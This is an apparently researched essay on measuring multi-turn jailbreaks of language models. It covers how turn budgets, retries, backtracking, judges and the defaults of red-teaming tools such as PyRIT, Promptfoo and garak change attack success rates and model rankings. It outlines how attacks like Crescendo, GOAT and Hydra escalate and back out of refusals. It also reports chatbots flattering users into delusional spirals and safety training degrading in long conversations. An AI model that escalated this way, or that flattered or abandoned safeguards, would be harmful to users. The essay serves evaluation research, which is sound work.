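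Safe and unsafe replies often occur in the same conversation. In Jamil and Schmitt's test, 72.9% of first replies were safe, a label that covers warnings and referrals to a doctor as well as refusals. But 44.7% of all conversations began with a safe reply and later gave unsafe guidance. A count of conversations with at least one safe reply would include all of these. In the same data, the unsafe rate was 26.4% for first replies, 47.5% for all replies, and 71.6% for conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

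The per-reply refusal rate can also rise with the turn budget if the harness stops at the first harmful reply. Suppose one conversation ends with a harmful reply at turn 1 and another consists entirely of refusals. With a budget of 10 turns, 10 of the 11 replies are refusals, or 91%. With a budget of 30, the rate is 97% because the second conversation contributes more refusals. Averaging the two conversations' refusal rates instead gives 50% at either budget.

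## Can the turn budget change the ranking of models and attacks?

The turn budget can change a ranking when two cumulative harm curves cross, as they do for the invented steady and first-turn models. This happened in the PsychJail results, where Mistral 7B had the lowest success rate of the four targets with one turn but the highest with two, while Llama 3.1 8B went from second-highest to lowest. The gap between these two models was only 4 points with one turn, which could be chance, but almost 13 with two. Each target had its own trained attacker, so a shared attacker might have produced a different order.

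Two studies from May 2026, one comparing attacks and the other comparing models, report much larger changes in ranking, but neither changed only the turn budget.

### More search, same turn budget

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to compare multi-turn attacks under equal conditions. They ran five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. The attacks were Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the messages for all five.

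The main budget in this study is the number of *interactions*. An interaction is one message to the target and its reply, so a retry uses an interaction but not a turn. In the generous setting, each attack searched as widely as it was originally designed to, with up to 50 interactions per request. In the limited setting, every attack could use at most 10 interactions, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts.

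The limited setting restricted some attacks more than others. X-Teaming went from ten strategies per request to one, and ActorBreaker from five plans to one. Crescendo follows a single strategy in both settings, so it lost only retries (from ten per turn to three) and unused interactions.

The table gives the success rates on GPT-5. In the first two columns of results, each attack's own judge decides what counts as a success. In the last two columns, three judges have to agree.

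| Attack on GPT-5 | Own judge, up to 50 interactions | Own judge, up to 10 | Three judges, up to 50 | Three judges, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With its own judge, Chain of Attack lost 35 points when the budget shrank and X-Teaming lost 25, while Crescendo stayed near 24%. On one target, Chain of Attack went from 10 points ahead of Foot-in-the-Door to almost 20 points behind it, and Crescendo overtook ActorBreaker. On each of the other three targets, Crescendo overtook X-Teaming. Across all four targets, the smaller budget reversed the order of 7 of the 40 pairs of attacks (ten per target).

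The turn budget was five in both settings, so none of this shows its effect. Retries, restarts, strategies and total interactions changed together. The limit of 10 interactions could still have shortened some conversations. An attack that used all its retries would send four messages per turn and reach that limit during the third turn.

#### Restarts or retries?

A later experiment in the same study helps separate these changes. Zhang and colleagues reran X-Teaming with up to 20 interactions, but still used one strategy, three retries per turn and five turns.

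| X-Teaming's budget | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 interactions, 1 strategy | 71.7% | 31.8% | 69.2% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| 20 interactions, 1 strategy | 81.8% | 32.7% | 74.2% | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| 50 interactions, up to 10 strategies | 87.9% | 56.6% | 89.9% | 76.6% | 77.8% |

Doubling the interactions added less than 5 points on average, and less than 1 point on GPT-5. Increasing the budget further, to 50 interactions and ten strategies, added almost 19 points. Most of X-Teaming's advantage in the generous setting therefore seems to come from starting new conversations with new plans. Its result in that setting is close to an ASR@10, while its result in the limited setting comes from a single conversation.

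A larger budget doesn't always favour the attacks that can use it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) recorded the step at which iterative attacks first succeeded, where a step is a rewrite of the request, as in PAIR, rather than a conversation turn. With the TAP attack, 247 of the 477 successes on Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and few came after the third. On Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study, the strongest attack was PAP, which makes no rewrites.

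#### The targets mostly keep their order

In MT-JailBench, the budget had less effect on the ranking of the targets than on the ranking of the attacks. The four targets form six pairs for each of the five attacks, and the smaller budget reversed the order of only 3 of these 30 pairs. In those 3 pairs, the attack's success rates against the two targets were less than 8 points apart with either budget. Every attack succeeded least often against GPT-5, with both budgets and both ways of judging.

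The gaps did change in size. With the generous budget, Chain of Attack succeeded on 81.1% of requests with GPT-5 and 83.7% with Llama 3 8B, so the two models looked about equally weak. With the limited budget, the rates were 45.9% and 62.9%. A large budget can hide a difference between two models if the attack eventually succeeds on almost every request.

Changing the attack can reverse the ranking of two models even when the turn budget is the same. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 models with up to 20 interactions each. Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of requests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2% with GPT-5, while X-Teaming succeeded on 3.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 32.7% with GPT-5.

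### Judges reorder the attacks more than the budget does

The attacks in MT-JailBench used different definitions of success. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door each used a yes-or-no judge adapted from its original paper, while the other three shared a judge with a 5-point scale. Zhang and colleagues rescored the results with all three judges and counted an attack as successful only if all three judges rated it a success.

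On GPT-4o with the generous budget, requiring all three judges to agree lowered Foot-in-the-Door's success rate from 86.8% to 17.6%, but Crescendo's only from 74.2% to 64.8%. Across the four targets, requiring agreement reversed the ranking within 20 of the 40 pairs of attacks, while cutting the budget reversed 7. The order of the two changes makes little difference. Requiring agreement also reversed 20 pairs with the limited budget, and cutting the budget reversed 8 when all three judges had to agree.

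The budget still affects which attack comes first when the judges have to agree. X-Teaming leads on all four targets with the generous budget. With the limited budget, it leads only on GPT-5, and Crescendo leads on the other three.

All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so their disagreements come mainly from how the instructions define success. On the Foot-in-the-Door attack, the judge from Chain of Attack found fewer than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to it and inflate its results. The three judges may also make the same mistakes because they share a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

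The agreement rule may underestimate the attacks with lenient judges. As with TRACE in the previous section, Foot-in-the-Door may stop as soon as its own judge accepts a reply, and it might have scored higher than 17.6% if it had continued under a stricter judge.

### Fifteen closed models under two kinds of test

Cisco, a networking and security company, has published a comparison of models rather than attacks. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and, on average, 466 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. These are some of the success rates:

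| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

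The models rank very differently on the two tests. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest single-turn rate of all 15 models, but Nova 2 Lite has the lowest multi-turn rate. Gemini 3 Pro is about 46 points below Nova Lite on the single-turn test and about 44 points above it on the multi-turn test.

Combining the two tests into one score hides this. Cisco's public leaderboard uses a security score that, according to Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, gives the tests equal weight. The rates above would then average 45.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 46.2% for Nova Lite, nearly a tie. If the multi-turn test counted for 60%, the averages would be 51.3% and 42.8%, and Nova Lite would look clearly safer.

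#### Why Nova Lite's fall matters

Under any-turn scoring, extra turns can't lower a success rate, as the previous section explained. If the multi-turn attacks had continued the single-turn conversations, Nova Lite's multi-turn rate would have been at least its single-turn rate of 63.61%, but it was 28.87%. Chance can't explain the gap, because the sampling error is only about 2 points for the single-turn rate and 4 for the multi-turn rate.

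The two tests must therefore differ in more than length, and one known difference is the prompts. Cisco's team chose the single-turn prompts partly because they had high success rates, and many already contained a manipulation technique. The multi-turn attacks followed conversational strategies such as role-play or gradual escalation. A model could be weak against the single-turn techniques but fairly resistant to the multi-turn strategies. The scoring may also differ. Conley and Chang count a multi-turn attack as successful if it achieved the attacker's objective, but this definition doesn't specify whether the judge considered every reply or only the last one.

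The same differences could have affected the models whose rates rose. They changed Nova Lite's rate by at least 34.7 points under any-turn scoring. Longer conversations may explain some or even most of Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point rise, but the study can't show how much.

#### Missing turn budget

Conley and Chang don't specify the turn budget, attacker model or judge in their text. They list turn depth as a dimension of the evaluation but don't report results by depth. A reader can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro's 73.35% is the rate after three turns or thirty.

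Cisco's earlier study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both wrote the attacks and scored them. Attacks on all eight models succeeded more often in conversations than as single prompts, with average success rates of 64.21% and 13.11%. The ranking of models changed here too. Gemma 3 1B had the fifth-lowest single-turn rate (15.33%) but the lowest multi-turn rate (25.86%).

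Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety. But Gemma has only a billion parameters, and it may also have often been unable to follow a long conversation well enough to give the attacker what it wanted. Either explanation could account for a lower attack success rate, and this study doesn't distinguish between them.

The earlier study used 96 harmful goals with five strategies for each, which helps clarify what the newer study counts. The newer study reports 6,986 attacks in 1,456 "conversations", or about 97 conversations per model and 4.8 attacks per conversation. A "conversation" is therefore probably one goal, and an "attack" one attempt at it. If so, the published rates are the percentages of attempts that succeeded, and the percentage of goals reached in at least one attempt would be higher. For Claude Opus 4.5, that percentage could range from about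 11%, if all the successes fell on the same few goals, to more than 50%, if they were spread across many goals.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as monitoring and filters, and adds that the findings inform its product Cisco AI Defense. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and some would be hard to attribute to commercial interest. For example, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks in the same test. But Cisco sells protection against such attacks and benefits from high success rates, so it matters more that the study doesn't report its turn budget or judge.

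### When can two success rates be compared?

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare (*conceptual coherence*) and each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate (*measurement validity*).

To define that quantity, testers need to specify three things:

- what counts as a success
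- which harmful goals the test represents
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources

The turn budget falls under the third item. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. Both numbers may be correct, and a larger sample would make each more precise, but comparing them would still not show which treatment is better. Comparing a harm rate after five turns with one after ten has the same problem.

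#### One attempt against 392

Their main example is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. An attack called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older attack, GCG. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each request, using 49 different settings for how the model chooses its words, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG had a single reply. If each reply has just a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

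1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the different settings mattered by sampling 49 replies to each request under every setting. The average chance that a single reply would be harmful stayed at about 20% for most settings, but the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose sharply with the more random settings. Although randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, it raised many others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a harmful reply in 49 attempts.

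Repeating a plain question can also work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, most of which had about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of asking the plain question once. Their best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of requests with Llama 2 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same model each plain question 50 times, with its output set to be very random, and got at least one success on 83%. They used a different judge, so the 5-point gap isn't exact. But most of the other jailbreaks succeeded on less than 60% of requests with this model, so they may have been less effective than repeating the plain question.

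#### The same judge can be unfair

Using one judge for everything doesn't guarantee the second condition. Suppose two models each give harmful replies 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If it catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, it will report a harmful-reply rate of 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model, it will report 60%. The second model will appear 14 points worse even though the two are equally safe.

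Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

They add that using identical procedures is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. Giving every attack the same number of turns therefore doesn't guarantee that a comparison is valid. In the tests of R³ described earlier, GOAT made most of its gains in the first few messages, while ActorAttack made most of its gains late. Giving both attacks five turns would fairly show which one is better in five turns, but it would be weak evidence of which could do more damage with twenty.

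#### Applying the conditions to MT-JailBench

In the first results column of the GPT-5 table, Chain of Attack scores 81.1% and Crescendo scores 24.1%. These scores come from different judges and different amounts of search, so the 57-point gap is not evidence that Chain of Attack is the stronger method. In the last column, Chain of Attack is 7 points behind.

That last column comes much closer because all five attacks have the same requests, attacker model, turn limit, interaction limit and judges. It supports narrow claims, such as that Crescendo succeeds more often than Chain of Attack in one conversation of up to five turns and ten interactions. It doesn't show that Crescendo is the best attack overall, since X-Teaming does better when it can start again with a new plan. Neither budget is the correct one, since someone worried about a casual user might care more about the limited setting,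 and someone worried about a determined attacker might care more about the generous one.

Even the limited setting isn't completely equal, because the interaction limit counts messages to the target but not the attacker's private drafts. Chain of Attack can write up to three versions of a message on each retry and send the one that best fits its plan. The judging may also be biased, because GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the four targets. Chouldechova and colleagues mention evidence that AI judges favour their own output, which could make GPT-4o's rates less comparable with those of the other targets.

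#### Applying them to Cisco's results

Cisco says it tested all 15 models with the same harness and sets of prompts, so comparing two models on one of the tests is reasonable. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro are almost 49 points apart on the multi-turn test, and judge errors could explain a gap that large only if the judge were very inconsistent. Smaller gaps are less certain. Nova 2 Lite's 3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is within the sampling error, even without counting judge errors.

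Comparing one model's single-turn and multi-turn rates fails the first condition, because the prompts, the goals and the attacker's resources may all have changed. The difference between the two rates measures how much worse or better the model did on one set of attacks than on another, not the effect of extra turns on the model. That can be useful to a buyer, but ranking models by this difference would not rank them by their resistance to long conversations.

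#### Changing only the number of rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the test fixed and changes only how many rounds count. It uses 21 scenarios in which an attacker tries to manipulate an AI agent. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded when only the attacker's first message counted, rising to between 8.3% and 19.0% when 15 rounds were allowed. A one-round test would have made the defending models look equally safe, because almost no attacks succeeded against any of them.

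The defending models had no memory of earlier rounds, so they did not weaken from one round to the next. The increase comes from further attempts and from what the attacker learned between them. The first-round rate may understate what an attacker with only one chance could achieve, as with other results taken from the start of a longer run.

More rounds didn't produce a stable ranking either. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, rates that Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. On one scenario, however, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% against GPT-5.4. Agreement between the scenarios' rankings was only 0.21 on Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means every scenario ranks the models in the same order. Even with the budget fixed at 15 rounds, a different choice of scenarios could easily have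 put another model first.

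## Who chooses the turn budget, and are readers told?

Jain and colleagues chose 15 rounds for their comparison and published the number. Testing tools come with a default, so their users don't have to choose. Across six current tools, the defaults for multi-turn attacks and audits range from 5 to 30 turns, and the developers give little evidence for any of them.

For the invented steady model from earlier, the smallest of these default turn budgets would give a harm rate of 22.6% and the largest 78.5%. A team that kept the default settings could report either rate, depending only on which tool it used.

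### The defaults of six tools

The defaults for PyRIT are in two pages of Microsoft's PyRIT reference manual, *pyrit.executor.attack.CrescendoAttack* and *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*. The sources for the other tools are Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* and *GOAT Technique for Jailbreaking LLMs*, and Meridian Labs' guide to running audits. LangWatch's *Module scenario.red_team_agent* contains the code of Scenario, a toolkit for testing AI agents, and garak is an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. Developers change these settings, so the table gives the date of each tool's documentation or code.

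| Tool and attack | Turn budget | Backtracks | What ends a conversation early | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, Crescendo (February 2026) | 10 | 10, not counted as turns | First success | Any reply that stays in the conversation |
| PyRIT, general attack (undated) | 10 | None | First success | Any reply |
| Promptfoo, Hydra (undated) | 10 | 10 | First success, or no backtracks left | Any reply |
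| Promptfoo, GOAT (September 2025) | 5 | None listed | First success | Any reply |
| Strands Agents, Crescendo (October 2026) | 10 | 10 | A score of 0.7 out of 1, or a tool call | A separate judge, from the full record |
| Strands Agents, GOAT (October 2026) | 5 | None | A score of 0.7 out of 1 | A separate judge, from the full record |
| LangWatch Scenario, Crescendo and GOAT (June 2026) | 30 | 10, counted as turns | Two scores in a row of at least 9 out of 10 | The tester's own judge and checks |
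| garak, GOAT (July 2026) | 5 | None | First success | The last turn |
| Petri, audit (May 2026) | 30 auditor turns | No limit listed | The auditor ends it | The whole transcript |

Promptfoo's general guide also gives example settings of five turns and five backtracks for Crescendo, and ten turns for Goblin, an attack that shares Hydra's mechanics. The guide doesn't label these settings as defaults.

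The same attack can have different turn budgets in different tools. LangWatch allows 30 turns for Crescendo and PyRIT allows 10, but the difference in the number of messages the target receives is smaller. LangWatch counts a backtrack as a turn, so the target receives at most 30 messages. PyRIT doesn't count backtracks, so its target can receive up to 20.

Two teams could also truthfully report running Crescendo with the same turn budget while sending very different numbers of messages. HiveTrace's *Crescendo Attack*, the manual for another version of Crescendo, lists a limit of ten turns, the same as PyRIT's. But HiveTrace also allows up to ten retries per turn after refusals, and up to ten whole conversations per request. If the retries are in addition to each turn's first message, the target could receive as many as 10 × 10 × 11 = 1,100 messages about one harmful request, 55 times PyRIT's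 maximum.

GOAT, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, has an attacker model choose from a set of techniques at each turn. Promptfoo, Strands Agents and garak give it five turns, while LangWatch gives it 30. LangWatch's developers note several ways their version follows the original paper, such as not writing an attack plan in advance, but don't explain the longer budget.

### Where the numbers come from

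Some developers copied their limits from the paper that introduced the Crescendo attack. HiveTrace marks its ten turns, ten conversations and ten retries as matching that paper. Microsoft doesn't give a reason for PyRIT's ten turns and ten backtracks, but PyRIT implements the same paper, so its limits probably come from there too. Microsoft kept those limits when it rewrote the software. They were already ten and ten in July 2025, when the attack had a different name in PyRIT.

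Copying the turn budget alone doesn't reproduce the original test. HiveTrace's version can start up to ten conversations, while a PyRIT attack holds only one. A PyRIT user who wants the same number of attempts has to repeat the attack.

Only GOAT's default has a stated finding behind it. Strands Agents justifies five turns by citing the original GOAT paper for the claim that returns diminish after a handful of turns. That paper is from 2024, and the success rates Promptfoo quotes from it are for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long surpassed. Five turns may still be enough, since GOAT also made most of its gains early in the tests of R³, but those targets were not much newer. MUSE chose five turns after success leveled off on its own targets, whereas a default applies to any model a user tests.

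LangWatch doesn't explain why it uses 30 turns, but it does explain its limit on backtracks. The limit is a third of the turn budget, rounded down, with a minimum of one, so a 30-turn run gets ten backtracks and a 5-turn run gets one. The developers argue that a fixed limit of ten would be more than a 5-turn run could use and too few for a 100-turn run against a resistant target. LangWatch's guide *red teaming*, which is two months older than this version of the code, gives a fixed limit of ten.

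This rule makes sense for an attacker, but it complicates any study of the turn budget. A team that raises LangWatch's turn budget from 5 to 30 also raises the number of backtracks from one to ten. For Crescendo, the attacker's plan changes too, because by default an AI model writes it in advance and divides the available turns into four phases. To change only the number of turns, the team would have to hold the number of backtracks constant and supply its own plan.

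#### Time and money

The other stated reasons are running time and cost. Promptfoo says more turns and backtracks make an attack more aggressive but slower and more expensive. It recommends running multi-turn attacks on a smaller number of tests, so testers with a fixed budget must choose between long conversations and broad coverage. Microsoft's *Crescendo Attack (Multi-Turn)*, a worked demonstration, uses seven turns and four backtracks instead of the defaults, and notes that seven turns can take a few minutes. Anyone who copies the demonstration gets at most 11 messages per request instead of 20.

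Long conversations are especially expensive because each turn resends the conversation history. In the token example from the first section, the target would process 197,250 tokens over 30 turns, enough for 41 separate five-turn conversations. Some providers discount repeated text, which would narrow the price gap.

In an audit with Petri, the auditor rereads the history at every turn, and Meridian Labs lists the turn limit as one of the two main ways to control costs. The other is compaction, which shortens the auditor's copy of a long history but loses some detail. Compaction is on by default, so an auditor with a high turn limit may have lost some of the early conversation by the last turns. The judge needs a context window large enough for the whole transcript, including every branch that the auditor abandoned.

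Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists three default strategies, none of which is among the company's five multi-turn strategies. Someone who runs the tool without adding a strategy therefore does not test how the target holds up in a longer conversation, regardless of the defaults for Hydra and GOAT.

### When the setting differs from the test

Even a published turn budget can be wrong if the team took it from the settings instead of the transcripts. In August 2026, Strands Agents had a ceiling of 50 turns and "silently clamped" any higher setting, so a user who asked for 100 turns would have got 50. For a model with a hazard of 0.5% per turn, the harm rate is 22% after 50 turns and 39% after 100, so reporting the 50-turn result as a "100-turn test" would have made the model look much safer than it was.

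Strands' version of Crescendo can also end after a single turn. By default, it stops as soon as the target calls a tool, because continuing could mean escalating past a real action, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, or deleting that action from the conversation. But some agents look something up before every answer, even a refusal. Strands Agents warns that every conversation with such a target ends after one turn, so the attack never escalates. The tester can switch this rule off for agents whose tools only read information. If the tester forgets, a low success rate from a "ten-turn" attack will reflect only the target's answers to opening messages.

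The type of target can also change the number of backtracks. Hydra normally resends the whole conversation, so it can leave out a refused exchange. Many products keep their own record of the conversation and accept only the newest message. Promptfoo automatically sets Hydra's backtracks to zero for these products. A developer could therefore test a model directly with ten backtracks and a chatbot built on it with none. The attack might then succeed less often against the chatbot even if the chatbot's own safeguards did nothing.

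Clarifying questions can use up turns as well. A customer-service bot might ask what industry the user works in before it answers anything. With a budget of five turns, two questions like this could leave only three for the attack. Promptfoo has an optional feature that answers such questions, but it is off by default to save time and money.

Sometimes a software update changes how turns work without changing the default number of turns. Strands Agents gave PAIR a default of five turns in both August and October 2026. In August, Strands Agents ran the five messages as one continuing conversation, so a target that retained earlier messages could have its own refusals in context. By October, Strands Agents reset the target before each new message, which made each turn a separate attempt. A team that tested the same model before and after the update could get different success rates and attribute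 the difference to the model.

A default in the code may not apply to the actual run either. Hsiang-Jen Li's *Introduction to automated AI security auditing framework petri* (2025), a blog post, reproduces a script from an early version of Petri for comparing several models. A function in the script has a default of 10 turns, but the script sets the limit to 40 when it creates the tests, so someone who checked only the default would get the wrong number.

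### What stopping at the first success does to the record

Most of the tools in the table stop once the attack has succeeded. garak's stated reason is to avoid unnecessary calls to the models. If a tool records the turn of the first success, its results are still enough to plot a cumulative harm curve. But they can't be used to calculate how often the target would have gone back to refusing, or what the final-turn rate would have been if every conversation had run to its full length.

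The library chatbot from the section on scoring named the murderer at turn 2 and then refused twice. With a limit of four turns and accurate judges, and assuming that the chatbot behaves the same way each time, the tools would record this conversation differently:

| Tool and setting | Turns run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, general attack, default scoring | 2 | Attack succeeded |
| PyRIT, general attack, scoring only the last turn | 4 | Attack failed |
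| Promptfoo, GOAT, continuing after success | 4 | Attack succeeded at turn 2 |
| LangWatch Scenario | 4 | Depends on the tester's own judge and checks |

The second row comes from a single optional setting. Microsoft offers it to save calls to the judge when intermediate scores aren't needed, for example when generating conversations. The setting also switches off early stopping, so the attack always runs for the full number of turns. A user who turns it on to save money in a safety test also switches from any-turn to final-turn scoring, which can lower the success rate by tens of percentage points, as it did for GOAT in tests by Feng, Liu and colleagues.

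Promptfoo's option to continue after a success doesn't affect the verdict in this way, because the result is still based on the first reply that the judge flagged, even if the model later refuses. The tool also keeps the whole conversation, including information that would be lost by stopping early, although Promptfoo notes that continuing takes longer and costs more.

LangWatch stops only after two high scores in a row, so the chatbot's single slip would not have ended the conversation. This protects against random false alarms, much as having the judge score the same reply twice would. However, the number of turns no longer shows when the attack first succeeded. A successful run can't stop before turn 2, and a run in which the target gives harmful help only once continues to the turn limit.

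#### Final-turn scoring with an early stop

garak has one judge that decides when to stop and a separate detector that decides the result, and the detector sees only the last turn. If the first judge misses a harmful reply at turn 2 and the target refuses at turn 5, the harmful reply never reaches the detector.

An optional setting makes this worse. garak can generate several replies to each message and follow them as separate branches of the conversation. By default, it stops when any branch succeeds. With the optional setting, it waits until every branch has succeeded or reached the turn limit. If two of three branches succeed at turn 2 and the third continues to turn 5, the detector checks only turn 5, and the two successes are left out of the result. garak's documentation warns that this setting effectively captures only cases where all the branches succeed on the same turn.

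garak's GOAT test also uses only five harmful requests by default. With one reply per message, the success rate can then only be a multiple of 20%, so random variation could easily hide the effect of a few extra turns.

#### Partial success and attacker refusals

In Strands, Crescendo and GOAT stop at a score of 0.7, but Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* counts an attack as successful from 0.3 upwards, which includes replies that give only partial help. A Crescendo attack that gets partial help at turn 2 and nothing afterwards therefore runs for all ten turns and still counts as a success. Someone who used the number of turns as the time of the first failure would place it eight turns too late. Testers can raise the success threshold to 0.7 so that only substantial successes count.

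The attacker model can also refuse. If its refusal were sent to the target, the target would reply harmlessly and appear to have resisted an attack. Strands Agents therefore checks each message for a refusal before sending it. If it finds one, it ends the attack and counts it as an error, unless earlier turns had already produced a success. Errors are left out of the success rate.

Leaving out the errors creates a smaller problem, because it discards the turns that the target passed before the attacker refused. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed, 50 reach the turn limit and 30 end in an attacker refusal, the reported rate is 20 out of 70, or 29%. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would give 20%, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate would lie between the two. Strands' report includes the number of errors for each attack, so a reader could calculate both rates if the team published the report.

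### What published results tell readers

If a published result names the tool but not its settings, readers can't tell how many turns the test allowed. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's announcement of Petri's third version doesn't give the turn limits of those assessments, which is normal for a software announcement. Readers can't reliably infer the limits from Petri's default, because the settings vary between documented uses. The guide by Meridian Labs has a default of 30 turns and examples with 15 and 20, and the early script reproduced by Li ran with 40.

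Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, partly so that people see Petri's results as neutral. Independent ownership helps people trust the software and its scoring instructions, but whoever runs the audit still chooses the turn limit, and that may be the developer of the model being tested.

Readers also need to know how a team combined the scores from repeated runs of a scenario. Petri averages them by default, but the user can choose the maximum instead. If five runs score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 for a harmful behaviour, the average is 2.6 and the maximum is 9. The maximum tends to rise with the number of runs, for the same reason that ASR@N rises with N.

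Research papers vary in how much they disclose about turn budgets. Ozmen and Majumdar's published settings for PyRIT's Crescendo allowed up to 10 messages per attack, but a reader who assumed the defaults would expect twice as many. Conley and Chang's text gives no turn budget. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark has no turn budget to report because it tests single-turn attacks.

#### A success rate that lost its label

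People who quote a result may leave out its settings, even when the original paper reports them. Promptfoo quotes GOAT's success rates as 97% against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, and correctly labels both as ASR@10. A comment in LangWatch's code gives the result as "97% ASR", without the number of attempts.

The missing label makes a large difference. If attempts are independent and requests are equally difficult, a success rate of only 30% per attempt produces an ASR@10 of about 97%. If every attempt on a request has the same outcome, the per-attempt rate is also 97%. For the 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, the per-attempt rate could be anywhere from 19% to 88%. A user who runs GOAT once per request can't tell from the ASR@10 how often it will succeed.

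#### Settings that affect the attacker

To repeat a test, a reader may need to know the size of the scan as well as all the turn settings. Hydra keeps a memory throughout a scan, including refusals and tactics that worked, and later tests can use it. With the same model and the same ten-turn budget, a scan of 500 tests could therefore produce a higher success rate than a scan of 50. The order of the tests could also matter.

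Teams often already have the information readers would need. Microsoft's PyRIT stores the turns and backtracks of each Crescendo attack, garak labels each conversation with its turn number, and Promptfoo can keep the whole conversation along with every successful attack in it. To publish the number of turns each attack used, teams using these tools would mostly need to copy it from files the software has already written.

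## Does conversation length matter when nobody is attacking?

In most of the tests so far, an attacker tries to get something that the target should refuse. Most people who talk to a chatbot for hours have no such aim, but they can still come to harm if it agrees with a delusion, flatters them or responds badly when they are in distress. Length matters here too, but its effect is less consistent. Some models respond worse as the conversation grows, others become more cautious, and some kinds of failure show no clear change.

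One difference is that there is no fixed harmful request, so no single reply marks the moment of failure. Harm may instead build up over many replies that each look minor. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes this mathematically. A user starts out 50% sure of some belief, and a chatbot chooses which facts to report. In the simulations, a supporting fact is 1.5 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. Hearing one such fact moves a trusting user from 50% to 60%, which seems harmless. But if the supporting facts outnumber the opposing ones by ten, the user's confidence reaches

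1.5¹⁰ / (1 + 1.5¹⁰) = 98.3%.

In simulated conversations of 100 rounds, a flattering chatbot made such spirals worse than factual errors alone would. Any-turn scoring could miss this harm, so a judge would have to read the whole transcript, which gets harder as the transcript grows.

Longer conversations can also lead to safer responses. Unlike an attacker, who usually hides their goal, a person in distress often reveals more over time, which gives the model more reason to be careful.

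### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it gives an answer that goes against OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates or turn counts.

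Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI described a new test of long conversations on which models were especially likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" and that the newest one held up better over long conversations than its predecessors. OpenAI doesn't specify there how many turns count as long.

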